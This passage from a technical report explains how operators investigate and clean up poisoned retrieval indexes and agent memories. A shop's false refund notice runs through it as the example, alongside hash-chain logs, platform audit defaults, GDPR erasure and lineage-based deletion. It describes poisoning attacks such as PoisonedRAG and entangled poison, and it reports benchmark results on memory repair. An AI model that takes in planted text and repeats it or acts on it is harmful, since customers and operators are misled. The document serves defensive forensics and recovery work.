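Changing the second entry changes its hash and every later one. A forger could restore the final hash of 73 under the toy rule by also changing the third entry to 46, but finding such an entry is not feasible with SHA-256.

Tamper-evident logging is older than language models. According to *VCT* (2026), Schneier and Kelsey combined hash chains with keys that change over time, so that an attacker who takes over the logging computer can't alter earlier entries unnoticed. *VCT* applies tamper-evident logging to chatbot transcripts.

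Someone who controls both the log and the program that checks it can rewrite a hash chain from any point and recalculate all the later hashes. They can also delete the most recent entries, because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall*, a screening system for genome design, therefore supports storing the latest hash and the number of entries elsewhere. For this purpose, *aiAuthZ* (2026), which controls what AI agents may do, suggests storage that blocks deletion or a public transparency log.

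*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by language models, explains that how much recent history could disappear unnoticed depends on how often the system sends the latest hash to this outside store. If the shop sends it once a night, up to 24 hours of entries are unprotected. Sending it hourly reduces that maximum to one hour.

None of this ensures that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for AI agents, guarantees the integrity of the events it records but not that every event reaches it. If the shop's assistant did not log the chunks it retrieved on Tuesday, the chain would still be valid, but it could not be used to identify the deleted source.

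### Searching the index as it was on Tuesday

A log covers individual answers. An operator can also keep old versions of the whole index, so that investigators can search it as it was at a past moment. Instead of removing a chunk, the system records the time $a_c$ when chunk $c$ entered the index and the time $r_c$ when it left. The index at time $t$ then consists of

$$\{c : a_c \le t < r_c\}$$

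The false notice has $a_c$ = Tuesday 02:00 and $r_c$ = Wednesday 02:00, so a search of the knowledge base as it stood on Tuesday at 20:00 includes the notice, and a search as of Wednesday morning does not. For ordinary questions, the system must search only the current version, or the deleted notice would keep appearing in answers.

The wiki has a different timeline, since the notice was there from Monday at 09:00 to Tuesday at 17:00. Investigators need both timelines. Database designers call records with two timelines bitemporal. *Amnesia by Design, Memory By Necessity* (2026) combines this design with a trail from each conclusion to the passage and document version that support it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a similar design for an agent's memory. One program only adds to a permanent source record, and another builds the searchable memory from it,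 noting where each item came from. If someone later finds a fault in the memory, the original observations are still there.

With a versioned index, the shop could run RAGForensics or RAGOrigin on Tuesday's collection even if nobody had made a backup. However, repeating the search may not return the same chunks, because approximate searches can vary and the operator may have changed the embedding model, so the retrieval log is better evidence of what the customer's prompt contained.

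### What the platforms keep by default

Companies often depend on whatever their software stores without special configuration. Microsoft's and Amazon's documentation describes the following records.

| Record | On by default? | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot audit record | Yes, if the company has auditing turned on | User, time, message identifiers, and the name, address and identifier of each file used | 180 days |
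| Copilot Studio audit record | The same | An identifier for the conversation, without its text | 180 days |
| Amazon Bedrock model log | No | Full prompt and answer, time, caller and model | Until the operator deletes the logging configuration |
| Amazon Bedrock ingestion log, managed knowledge bases | Needs a destination set by the operator | Status of each document processed | Depends on the destination |
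| Deleted SharePoint files | Yes | The file and its saved versions | 93 days, then 14 days in backups |

The Copilot record lists files but not passages. The common fields Microsoft describes include the model's name and version, but no chunk text, hash or index version. One field records whether Copilot detected a prompt injection in a file, but an ordinary false claim like the shop's notice would not trigger that detection.

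For custom agents, Microsoft says a separate security product "attempts to retrieve" the conversation's text and links to the files used. The standard version of Microsoft's audit service keeps records for 180 days by default, and Microsoft says longer retention requires the premium version.

Default logs can also have gaps. TonyRedmond (2025) reported in *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* that some audit records lacked details of the files Copilot used until Microsoft fixed the problem that August. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, adds that Microsoft did not notify customers. An older record that lists no files therefore doesn't prove that Copilot used none.

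Amazon's model log can hold the evidence that Microsoft's audit record lacks. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, it stores everything sent to the model, including the retrieved passages if the application put them in the prompt. It covers calls through only one of Amazon's access points. The log has no dedicated field for chunk identifiers or the source's author, but an application could record them in the labels it can attach to each call. AWS's ingestion log shows which documents a managed knowledge base processed, so it could help establish when a planted document became searchable.

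In a case like Eve's forged sales report, the Copilot audit record and the SharePoint recycle bin might together be enough to identify the source. The record would give the file's identifier, and an administrator could restore the file. According to Microsoft's *Restore deleted items from the site collection recycle bin*, a restored file keeps all its versions. A file deleted from the first recycle bin moves to a second, which only administrators and owners can use. But an administrator can empty the second bin, and SharePoint removes the oldest items when that bin is full. After the 93 days, Microsoft keeps backups for another 14 days, but it can use them to restore only a whole site collection, not a single file.

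The two retention periods differ, so if Eve deleted the report on the day of the answer, the audit record may still name the file from day 108 to day 180, when nobody can read it. The mismatch also affects edited files, because SharePoint can automatically delete old versions of a file that still exists, and Microsoft warns that nobody can then restore them from the recycle bin. A retention policy or legal hold on the site overrides this automatic deletion, so an investigator should ask for one immediately.

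### Holding new documents back

The waiting period described in the previous section, also called a holding period, can be longer or shorter, and its length determines both its benefit and its cost. Suppose the index updates continuously and removes deleted text at once. A document that is online for $D$ hours, with a holding period of $H$ hours, is then searchable for

$$E = \max(0,\ D - H)$$

hours. The shop's notice was on the wiki for 32 hours. If one customer an hour asks about returns, the holding period has these effects:

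| Holding period | Answers affected by the notice | Outdated answers after each genuine change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 0 |
| 12 hours | 20 | 12 |
| 24 hours | 8 | 24 |
| 48 hours | 0 | 48 |

A 48-hour hold thus prevents 32 false answers for each notice like this one, but causes 48 outdated answers each time the policy really changes. If the shop changes its policy four times a year, the hold causes 192 outdated answers. Counting answers alone, it does more good than harm only if it stops more than six such notices a year. That total includes honest mistakes that colleagues correct within two days, so reaching it is less unlikely than if only attacks counted.

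The shop can reduce the number of outdated answers by publishing planned changes two days early, with the date they take effect. If only one of the four changes has to wait, the number falls to 48, and two stopped notices a year are enough.

An attacker who leaves the text in place for longer than the holding period gets past it. The false page then has to stay where colleagues can see it. If the chance that somebody notices and reports it is 20% per day, the chance over two days is

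$$1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$$

and over seven days it is 0.79. The 20% is an assumption, and the real figure for a rarely visited wiki page could be close to zero. A hold therefore works better if the system shows new pages to the person responsible for the subject than if it merely waits.

The hold should apply to additions but not to deletions, because delaying deletions would keep a false document that is already searchable in the index for longer. An index usually treats an edit as a deletion followed by an insertion, so the old version of an edited document has to remain searchable until the new one is released. Otherwise, any edit to the refund policy would remove it from the assistant's sources for two days.

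### Keeping poison as labelled evidence

*MutMem*, the agent memory that keeps suspicious passages instead of deleting them, never changes a stored passage's text. It adds a signed label such as "unverified", "likely poison" or "refuted", and each new label refers to the previous one in a hash chain. If later evidence shows that a label was wrong, the system adds another without removing the first. Searches take the current label into account.

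The test mentioned earlier used the PoisonedRAG attack to plant 500 passages in 100 clusters, with five passages for each question. The detector recognised a cluster by the unusual words at the start of all its passages. At the end, all 500 planted passages had the "likely poison" label, as did four of 18,808 genuine ones.

When the system ignored the labels, planted passages reached the top five for 94 of the 100 questions, and it answered 40% correctly, compared with 71% without an attack. When it used the labels, no planted passage reached the top five, and it answered 65% correctly.

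The paper states several limits. Its author tuned the detector on the same 100 questions used to test it, so the results don't show how well it would recognise new attacks. For each question, the system searched only 100 genuine candidates plus the planted passages, rather than the full collection. A signature shows who added a label, not whether the label or the passage is true. Someone with full control of the database can still alter it, and the changes are detectable only if an independent copy of the verification data survives. An attacker who stole a signing key could add valid labels.

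The detector would probably leave the shop's single notice "unverified", but the shop would still have the notice's text and the record of who added it, which is most of what an investigation needs. An unverified passage also stays searchable, so after deleting it from the wiki, the shop would need another way to exclude it from answers. *MutMem* allows data to be destroyed only by erasing the entire memory, which is a problem when a single customer asks for her data to be removed.

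### When the law requires erasure

*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". Article 17 grants this right when, for example, the organisation no longer needs the data or the person withdraws the consent on which its use depends.

The log of the answer the customer received may contain her name and question, although the false refund notice contains no personal data about her. *MutMem*'s rule of keeping everything would preserve those details too. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) warns that logging is itself a use of personal data under the GDPR. It advises organisations to keep erased data out of their logs, store only what is essential and set an expiry date. In 2022, Belgian regulators reprimanded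 an organisation for recording too much about erasure requests in its logs.

Article 17 has five exceptions. An organisation may keep data to the extent that it needs them for:

- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation, or a task in the public interest or under official authority
- public health
- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would seriously impair that purpose
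- establishing, exercising or defending legal claims

The exception for legal claims is the most relevant to an investigation. If the customer demands a refund because of the assistant's promise, the shop can argue that it needs the answer she received and the retrieved text to defend itself. It may also need the name of the account that posted the notice. The words "to the extent that" make it hard to justify keeping every customer's conversations indefinitely because of one dispute. It is less clear whether the exception would cover a suspicion alone, when no claim is expected.

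Article 18, reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, lets a person ask an organisation to keep data about them but restrict its use. For example, a customer who contests the accuracy of her data can ask for the restriction while the shop checks it. The shop can't invoke Article 18 to refuse a request for erasure, because the right belongs to the customer.

Organisations already find these rules difficult. EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) summarises a survey by 32 data protection authorities, to which 764 organisations replied. Many excluded backups from erasure by default without giving a reason, and some relied on weak anonymisation instead of deleting data. The EDPB, the board that coordinates these authorities, is considering guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups. About 70% of the organisations received fewer than ten erasure requests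 a year, so a typical company could have someone check each request against open investigations. (Fewer than one in ten of the organisations contacted replied, so these figures may not be typical.)

The measures that could reconcile erasure with evidence each give up something:

| Measure | What an investigator still has | What remains of the personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Delete log entries after 30 days | Everything for 30 days, then nothing | Nothing after 30 days |
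| Let only a few people read the log | Everything | Everything, so refusing a request requires an exception |
| Encrypt each entry and destroy its key on request | The unencrypted fields, such as time and hashes | Unreadable text, and possibly a hash that someone could match by guessing |
| Store customers' details separately from chunk text | The retrieved text and its source | Nothing about the customer once the shop deletes her details |

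Keeping records for only a short time is the simplest measure, but it can fail when a wrong answer is discovered late. A customer who buys a jacket and hears she has 90 days to return it may not try until day 85. With a 30-day limit, the shop would have deleted the record long before anyone knew the answer was wrong.

Destroying an encryption key makes data unreadable even in backups that the operator can't rewrite, as *Forget the Lineage* (2026) explains in its design for erasing agents' memories. It also needn't break a hash chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers hashes of the content instead of the encrypted text, so the log still passes its checks after the text becomes unreadable, and the system records the erasure as a new entry. But someone could work out a short text, such as a name and a date of birth, by checking guesses against its hash, as with the number of days in the notice.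 The system can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the hash and destroying that key too.

Separate storage resolves most of the conflict for the shop. If the customer asks for erasure and no exception applies, the shop deletes her name and question but keeps the record that a chunk containing the 90-day promise was in a prompt on Tuesday at 20:00. The shop can still find out which account posted the notice, but it can no longer contact her.

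Separation doesn't help when the planted text is about a person. If someone planted a false page accusing a named employee of theft, she could ask the company to erase it, but the page is also evidence of what was done to her. *Amnesia by Design* describes five levels of forgetting, the highest of which is proof that nobody can reconstruct the deleted information. After an erasure at that level, investigators could no longer establish what the page had accused her of. The company should therefore ask her before deleting anything whether she wants the page kept under restricted use for a claim of her own.

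## How is the system cleaned once the source is known?

Suppose the shop has traced Tuesday's wrong answer to the false returns notice. The notice was removed from the wiki on Tuesday and from the index on Wednesday, so the remaining problem is whatever the assistant wrote from it in between. The shop has to find each of those items, withdraw it, write a replacement from clean sources, and tell the customers who received wrong answers.

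### Following the lineage

Say the assistant writes summaries of wiki pages for its own use and turns some of them into skills. While the notice was in the index, it wrote three items:

| Item | What the assistant wrote it from |
|---|---|
| Returns summary | False notice, refund policy |
| Service summary | Returns summary, delivery page |
| Returns skill | Service summary, refund form |

This table is the items' lineage, the record of which stored items came from which others. *Forget the Lineage* defines what a clean-up has to cover. If $\Phi$ is the set of bad sources and $\text{Anc}(o)$ is everything that item $o$ came from, directly or through other items, the clean-up covers

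$$\text{Cl}(\Phi) = \Phi \cup \{o : \text{Anc}(o) \cap \Phi \neq \emptyset\}$$

A program can find this set by starting with the notice and repeatedly adding any item written from something already in the set. The first round adds the returns summary, the second adds the service summary, and the third adds the skill. The fourth finds nothing new, so the search ends. The refund policy, delivery page and refund form are left out because none of them came from the notice.

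The shop should withdraw all three items before it rewrites any of them. If the service summary were still searchable while the assistant rewrote the returns summary, the assistant might retrieve it for context and copy the 90 days back in. The shop can then rebuild the returns summary from the refund policy, then the service summary from the new returns summary and the delivery page, and finally the skill. *Always-On Agents* describes a repair method called MemoRepair that also withdraws all descendants first and republishes a replacement only after validating it and everything it depends on.

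*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent repeatedly learned new skills from using older ones, some of which were harmful. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill descended from them recovered more, but not all of it. This second clean-up required knowing all the descendants, which few operators do.

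### When one link is missing

If the assistant had read the returns summary through a tool that bypassed the lineage record, the table would list only the delivery page as a source of the service summary. The search would find the returns summary and stop, leaving the service summary and the skill in use. The shop would see nothing wrong, because every item with a recorded link to the notice would be gone.

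The damage depends on where the gap is. If only the link between the service summary and the skill were missing, the search would overlook the skill alone. If a system records each link with probability $r$, independently of the others, the search finds an item at the end of a chain of $d$ links with probability

$$r^d$$

With $r = 0.9$, that is 90% for the returns summary but only 73% for the skill.

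Links can also disappear without a software fault, because summaries often drop their sources. *Always-On Agents* points out that this destroys the record needed to delete everything derived from an item. The survey also cites Kwon, who found that a memory that keeps an outdated conclusion but loses its source does worse than an empty one, because the system can no longer correct the conclusion. Storing the source first solved the problem.

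Where the lineage is incomplete, the shop can use dates instead. The notice became searchable at 02:00 on Tuesday, so the assistant can't have taken anything from the index's copy before then. The shop can withdraw every item with unknown sources that was written or changed since that time. This will catch the service summary and the skill, along with many harmless items.

### Recording everything the model saw

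A system can avoid most missing links by recording links automatically. *Forget the Lineage* compares two rules for this. The "sound" rule lists everything in the model's prompt, including new messages, recent conversation and retrieved memories, as a source of what the model then writes. The "attributed" rule lists only the three items whose embeddings are closest to the new text.

The sound rule doesn't require judging which passages the model used. The model can't have copied something from the prompt if it was never there, either directly or through an earlier item. This guarantee is limited because the model may know the same fact from training, another source may repeat it, or someone may have copied it out of the system.

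The researchers tested both rules on secrets rather than false claims. They planted 71 messages containing invented details, such as door codes, in ten long conversations, and a model with 7 billion parameters wrote memories from those conversations. They then deleted the planted messages and searched for the secrets using every file and the current encryption keys, as an attacker with that access would. In one setting, the model summarised whole sessions and was also given earlier memories. In the other, it extracted facts from four messages at a time, with no other input.

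| What the deletion covered | Secrets recovered, whole sessions | Secrets recovered, four messages at a time |
|---|---|---|
| The message, by ordinary deletion | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| The message, by destroying its encryption key | 67 | 69 |
| The message and its descendants, attributed rule | 13 | 0 |
| The message and its descendants, sound rule | 0 | 0 |

With the attributed rule, the attacker recovered only the topics of the 13 secrets, such as that someone had a new door code. A false return period could survive in the same way if the assistant included it in a summary about something else.

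To delete the memories descended from a source, the system derives each memory's encryption key from the keys of its sources. Destroying one source's key makes everything written from that source unreadable, even if nobody knows where the copies are. The shop would have to save any evidence it needs before destroying the key.

The researchers also examined mem0, one of the memory systems in the MemoryDojo tests, and found that its delete function saves a deleted memory's text in a history database. In a small test, mem0 wrote 11 memories from six messages containing three secrets. After the researchers deleted the three memories that matched, no remaining memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in the files. This history is useful to an investigator looking for planted text, but it also means that the delete function fails a user who wants something like a door code erased.

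mem0 also shows its model the last ten messages when it writes new memories. If the false claim came from a message, deleting the memory may therefore not be enough, because the model could extract the claim again while the message is still among those ten.

### How much innocent material the sound rule erases

The sound rule also deletes memories that contain nothing from the bad source, simply because the model saw both at the same time. If a memory rests on $f$ messages and a random share $p$ of all messages is deleted, the chance that the memory has to go is about

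$$1 - (1-p)^f$$

With four messages at a time, $f$ averaged 3.8, so deleting 1% of messages should erase about 4% of memories, and the researchers measured 3.8%. With whole sessions, $f$ averaged 181.5 because each summary also drew on earlier ones. Applying the formula to each memory and averaging the results gives a predicted loss of 77.2% of memories, and the researchers measured 73.0%.

These losses made answers worse. The researchers asked only about messages that had not been deleted, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how well its words matched the correct one. The system with session summaries fell from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting the lost memories from the surviving messages took 19 minutes and brought the score back to 27.9. The system that read four messages at a time started higher, at 31.8, and fell only to 30.7. Keeping the model's prompt small when it writes memories therefore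 makes a system easier to repair.

A clean-up after a poisoning usually starts from one known document rather than a random 1% of everything. In a test with a smaller model on five of the conversations, deleting a single message under the sound rule removed an average of 58 of the 967 memories, and 234 in the worst case. The attributed rule removed an average of 2.5. These numbers should apply to false claims as well as secrets, since neither rule depends on whether a text is true.

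### Two tests of recovery from poisoning

Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, tested recovery from poisoning itself. *memorywire* is a common format for the operations of different memory systems, and each entry has a field for its source. In the test, 30 poisoned entries went into a memory store. They belonged to five classes, called direct, laundered, entangled, dormant and procedural. Seven clean-up methods then received a Recovery-Completeness score:

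$$\text{RC} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{ER} \cdot \text{UR}}{\text{ER} + \text{UR}} \times \text{RR}$$

ER measures how much of the poison is removed, UR how much useful memory remains, and RR how well the store resists the poison's return. The overall score is zero if nothing is removed, because ER is zero, or if the whole store is wiped, because UR is zero. A method that removed half the poison, kept all useful memory and prevented any poison from returning would score 0.67.

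Deleting every entry from an untrusted source scored 0.64, the best result, and removed four of the five classes. If the classes were equally large, removing four of them would by itself give an ER of 0.8 and a score of 0.89, so the method must also have lost useful memories or let some poison return. A set of content detectors scored 0.036, close to doing nothing, because they check for signs of injected instructions and leaked secrets rather than plausible false statements.

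The test used a small benchmark that Munirathinam created, so it is better evidence for the large gap between the two methods than for the exact scores. This method also depends on correct source labels. The shop's notice came from its own wiki, which the assistant would normally trust, so the method would help only after an investigation had identified the notice as false.

Entangled poison is harmful text within a legitimate memory from a trusted source, so deleting the entry also deletes the genuine fact. No method removed any of this poison without destroying useful memory. *memorywire*'s recovery tool hides entries that look suspicious and leaves the decision to a person.

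Lineage can help clean some texts that mix true and false content. The service summary contains a false return period and correct delivery times, but these came from different pages, so the assistant can rewrite the summary without the notice. If the attacker had instead inserted the false sentence into the genuine refund policy, leaving out that page would also remove the correct rules, so the shop would need an earlier version of it.

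Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents lose useful memories during a repair in *MemSecBench*. They wrote 310 cases set in everyday work, such as processing a supplier's invoice, and ran them with 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. In each case, the agent first came across malicious content during a task. If it stored that content, the researchers asked it to repair its memory, then checked the result by comparing the memory's contents before and after, not by relying on the agent's own report of what it had deleted.

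| Check | Share of successfully poisoned cases that passed |
|---|---|
| The malicious content is gone or neutralised | 86.3% |
| All the required harmless memories survive | 62.5% |
| Both | 56.1% |

In 30.2% of cases, about a third of the successful removals, the agent removed the poison but also lost something it should have kept. Checking only whether the false claim was gone would have counted these cases as successes. In another 6.4% of cases, the agent kept everything harmless but left the poison in place.

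The combinations differed widely, with between 21% and 93% of cases passing both checks. Both extremes used the same memory system, A-MEM. With GPT-5.5 as the model, A-MEM passed 93% of the time in one agent program and 24% in another. An operator therefore can't rely on a result for the memory system alone and has to test the whole installation. (The researchers ran each case once per combination, and a language model judged the outcomes. It agreed with two human annotators on about 91% of a sample.)

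These agents had a harder task than the shop has, because the repair request was the same in every case and didn't name the poisoned memory. Knowing the source should make it easier to find what to remove. It may help less with the more common failure, since an agent that knows the source can still drop a harmless detail when it rewrites a memory.

### Broad and narrow deletion

The shop has several options, from removing almost nothing to resetting the whole memory.

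| What the shop removes | What may stay behind | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Only the notice | Both summaries and the skill | Nothing |
| Items that mention 90 days | Copies in other words | Little |
| Items linked by the attributed rule | Claims folded into less similar text | Some harmless items |
| Items linked by the sound rule | Copies made outside the system | Possibly most of its memory |
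| Everything since Tuesday 02:00 | Copies outside the memory | All genuine changes since then |

*Forget the Lineage* reports a smaller-model test in which removing the last few traces meant erasing many more memories. After the researchers had deleted 35 messages containing secrets, the attributed rule erased 21 memories written from them and left traces of three secrets. The sound rule left no traces but erased 491 memories, about half of the total. Which result is better depends on what the leftover traces could do. A skill that pays refunds automatically can do more harm than a summary that mentions returns in passing, so the shop should withdraw the skill on weaker evidence.

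A false return period only has to stop influencing answers and actions. Unlike a secret, it doesn't have to become unreadable. The shop can therefore hide everything the sound rule lists, check or rewrite it, and put the harmless items back. It needs to delete very little permanently, and it keeps the evidence. *memorywire*'s recovery tool supports this approach because it can preview a clean-up and the operator can restore what it removes. Lin and colleagues describe a similar design for skills, in which deleting a record withdraws any skill that relies on it from searches until the skill is repaired.

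The assistant can't use the items while they are hidden, and someone has to review them. Reviewing 500 items at one minute each would take more than eight hours. The shop can shorten the review by rewriting summaries automatically and having people check only skills and other items that trigger actions.

Restoring a snapshot of the whole memory is simpler because it needs no lineage. The snapshot must date from before the notice entered the index at 02:00 on Tuesday. One from Tuesday noon could already contain the false claim, even though it predates the notice's deletion. Lin and colleagues add that whoever restores a snapshot must also apply later deletions and changes in access rights. If a customer had her data erased on Wednesday, restoring Monday's snapshot without repeating that erasure would bring the data back.

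Few systems offer any of this. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* reviewed, 27 describe a way to roll back, and none reports how often recovery succeeds or how much overhead it adds. *MemSecBench*, which appeared a month later, reports success rates for one kind of repair. *Always-On Agents* also cites a benchmark that tests whether changes and deletions reach the entries that depend on them. Current systems scored 3% and 1% on two of its tasks.

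After the clean-up, the shop should ask about returns in a new conversation and inspect the stored items directly, because the false claim may still be in an item that the question didn't retrieve. Lin and colleagues describe a benchmark that compares a system after deletion with one that never received the deleted text, which helps to distinguish answers caused by leftovers from those the model would have given anyway.

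### Telling the people who received wrong answers

The answers are also descendants of the notice, but the shop can't withdraw them from customers' inboxes. To find them, it needs the retrieval log and the whole list of affected items. Answers that drew directly on the notice stopped on Wednesday at 02:00, but answers based on the two summaries continued until the clean-up. If the shop contacted only the customers whose answers used the notice, it would miss everyone the summaries misled later.

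The returns skill may also have approved late returns, so the shop has to review actions as well as answers. *Always-On Agents* argues that each action should link to the records that justified it, so that anyone who finds a bad record has a limited list of decisions to review. The survey also warns that repeating work after restoring an earlier state can trigger the same payment twice. Before the shop reruns Tuesday's returns with the corrected skill, it has to check which refunds it has already paid.

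The recovery tests in *memorywire* and *MemSecBench* stop at the state of the memory and do not cover notifying users. The shop can send a short message saying that the 90-day answer was wrong, that the correct period is 14 days, and that customers who relied on the wrong answer should contact the shop. Cleaning the system doesn't settle the legal question of whether the shop must honour the longer period.

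Employees need the message too, because they may have copied the false period into their own documents, as Bob did with the sales figures in ConfusedPilot. The assistant's lineage doesn't cover those copies, so the employees have to correct them.
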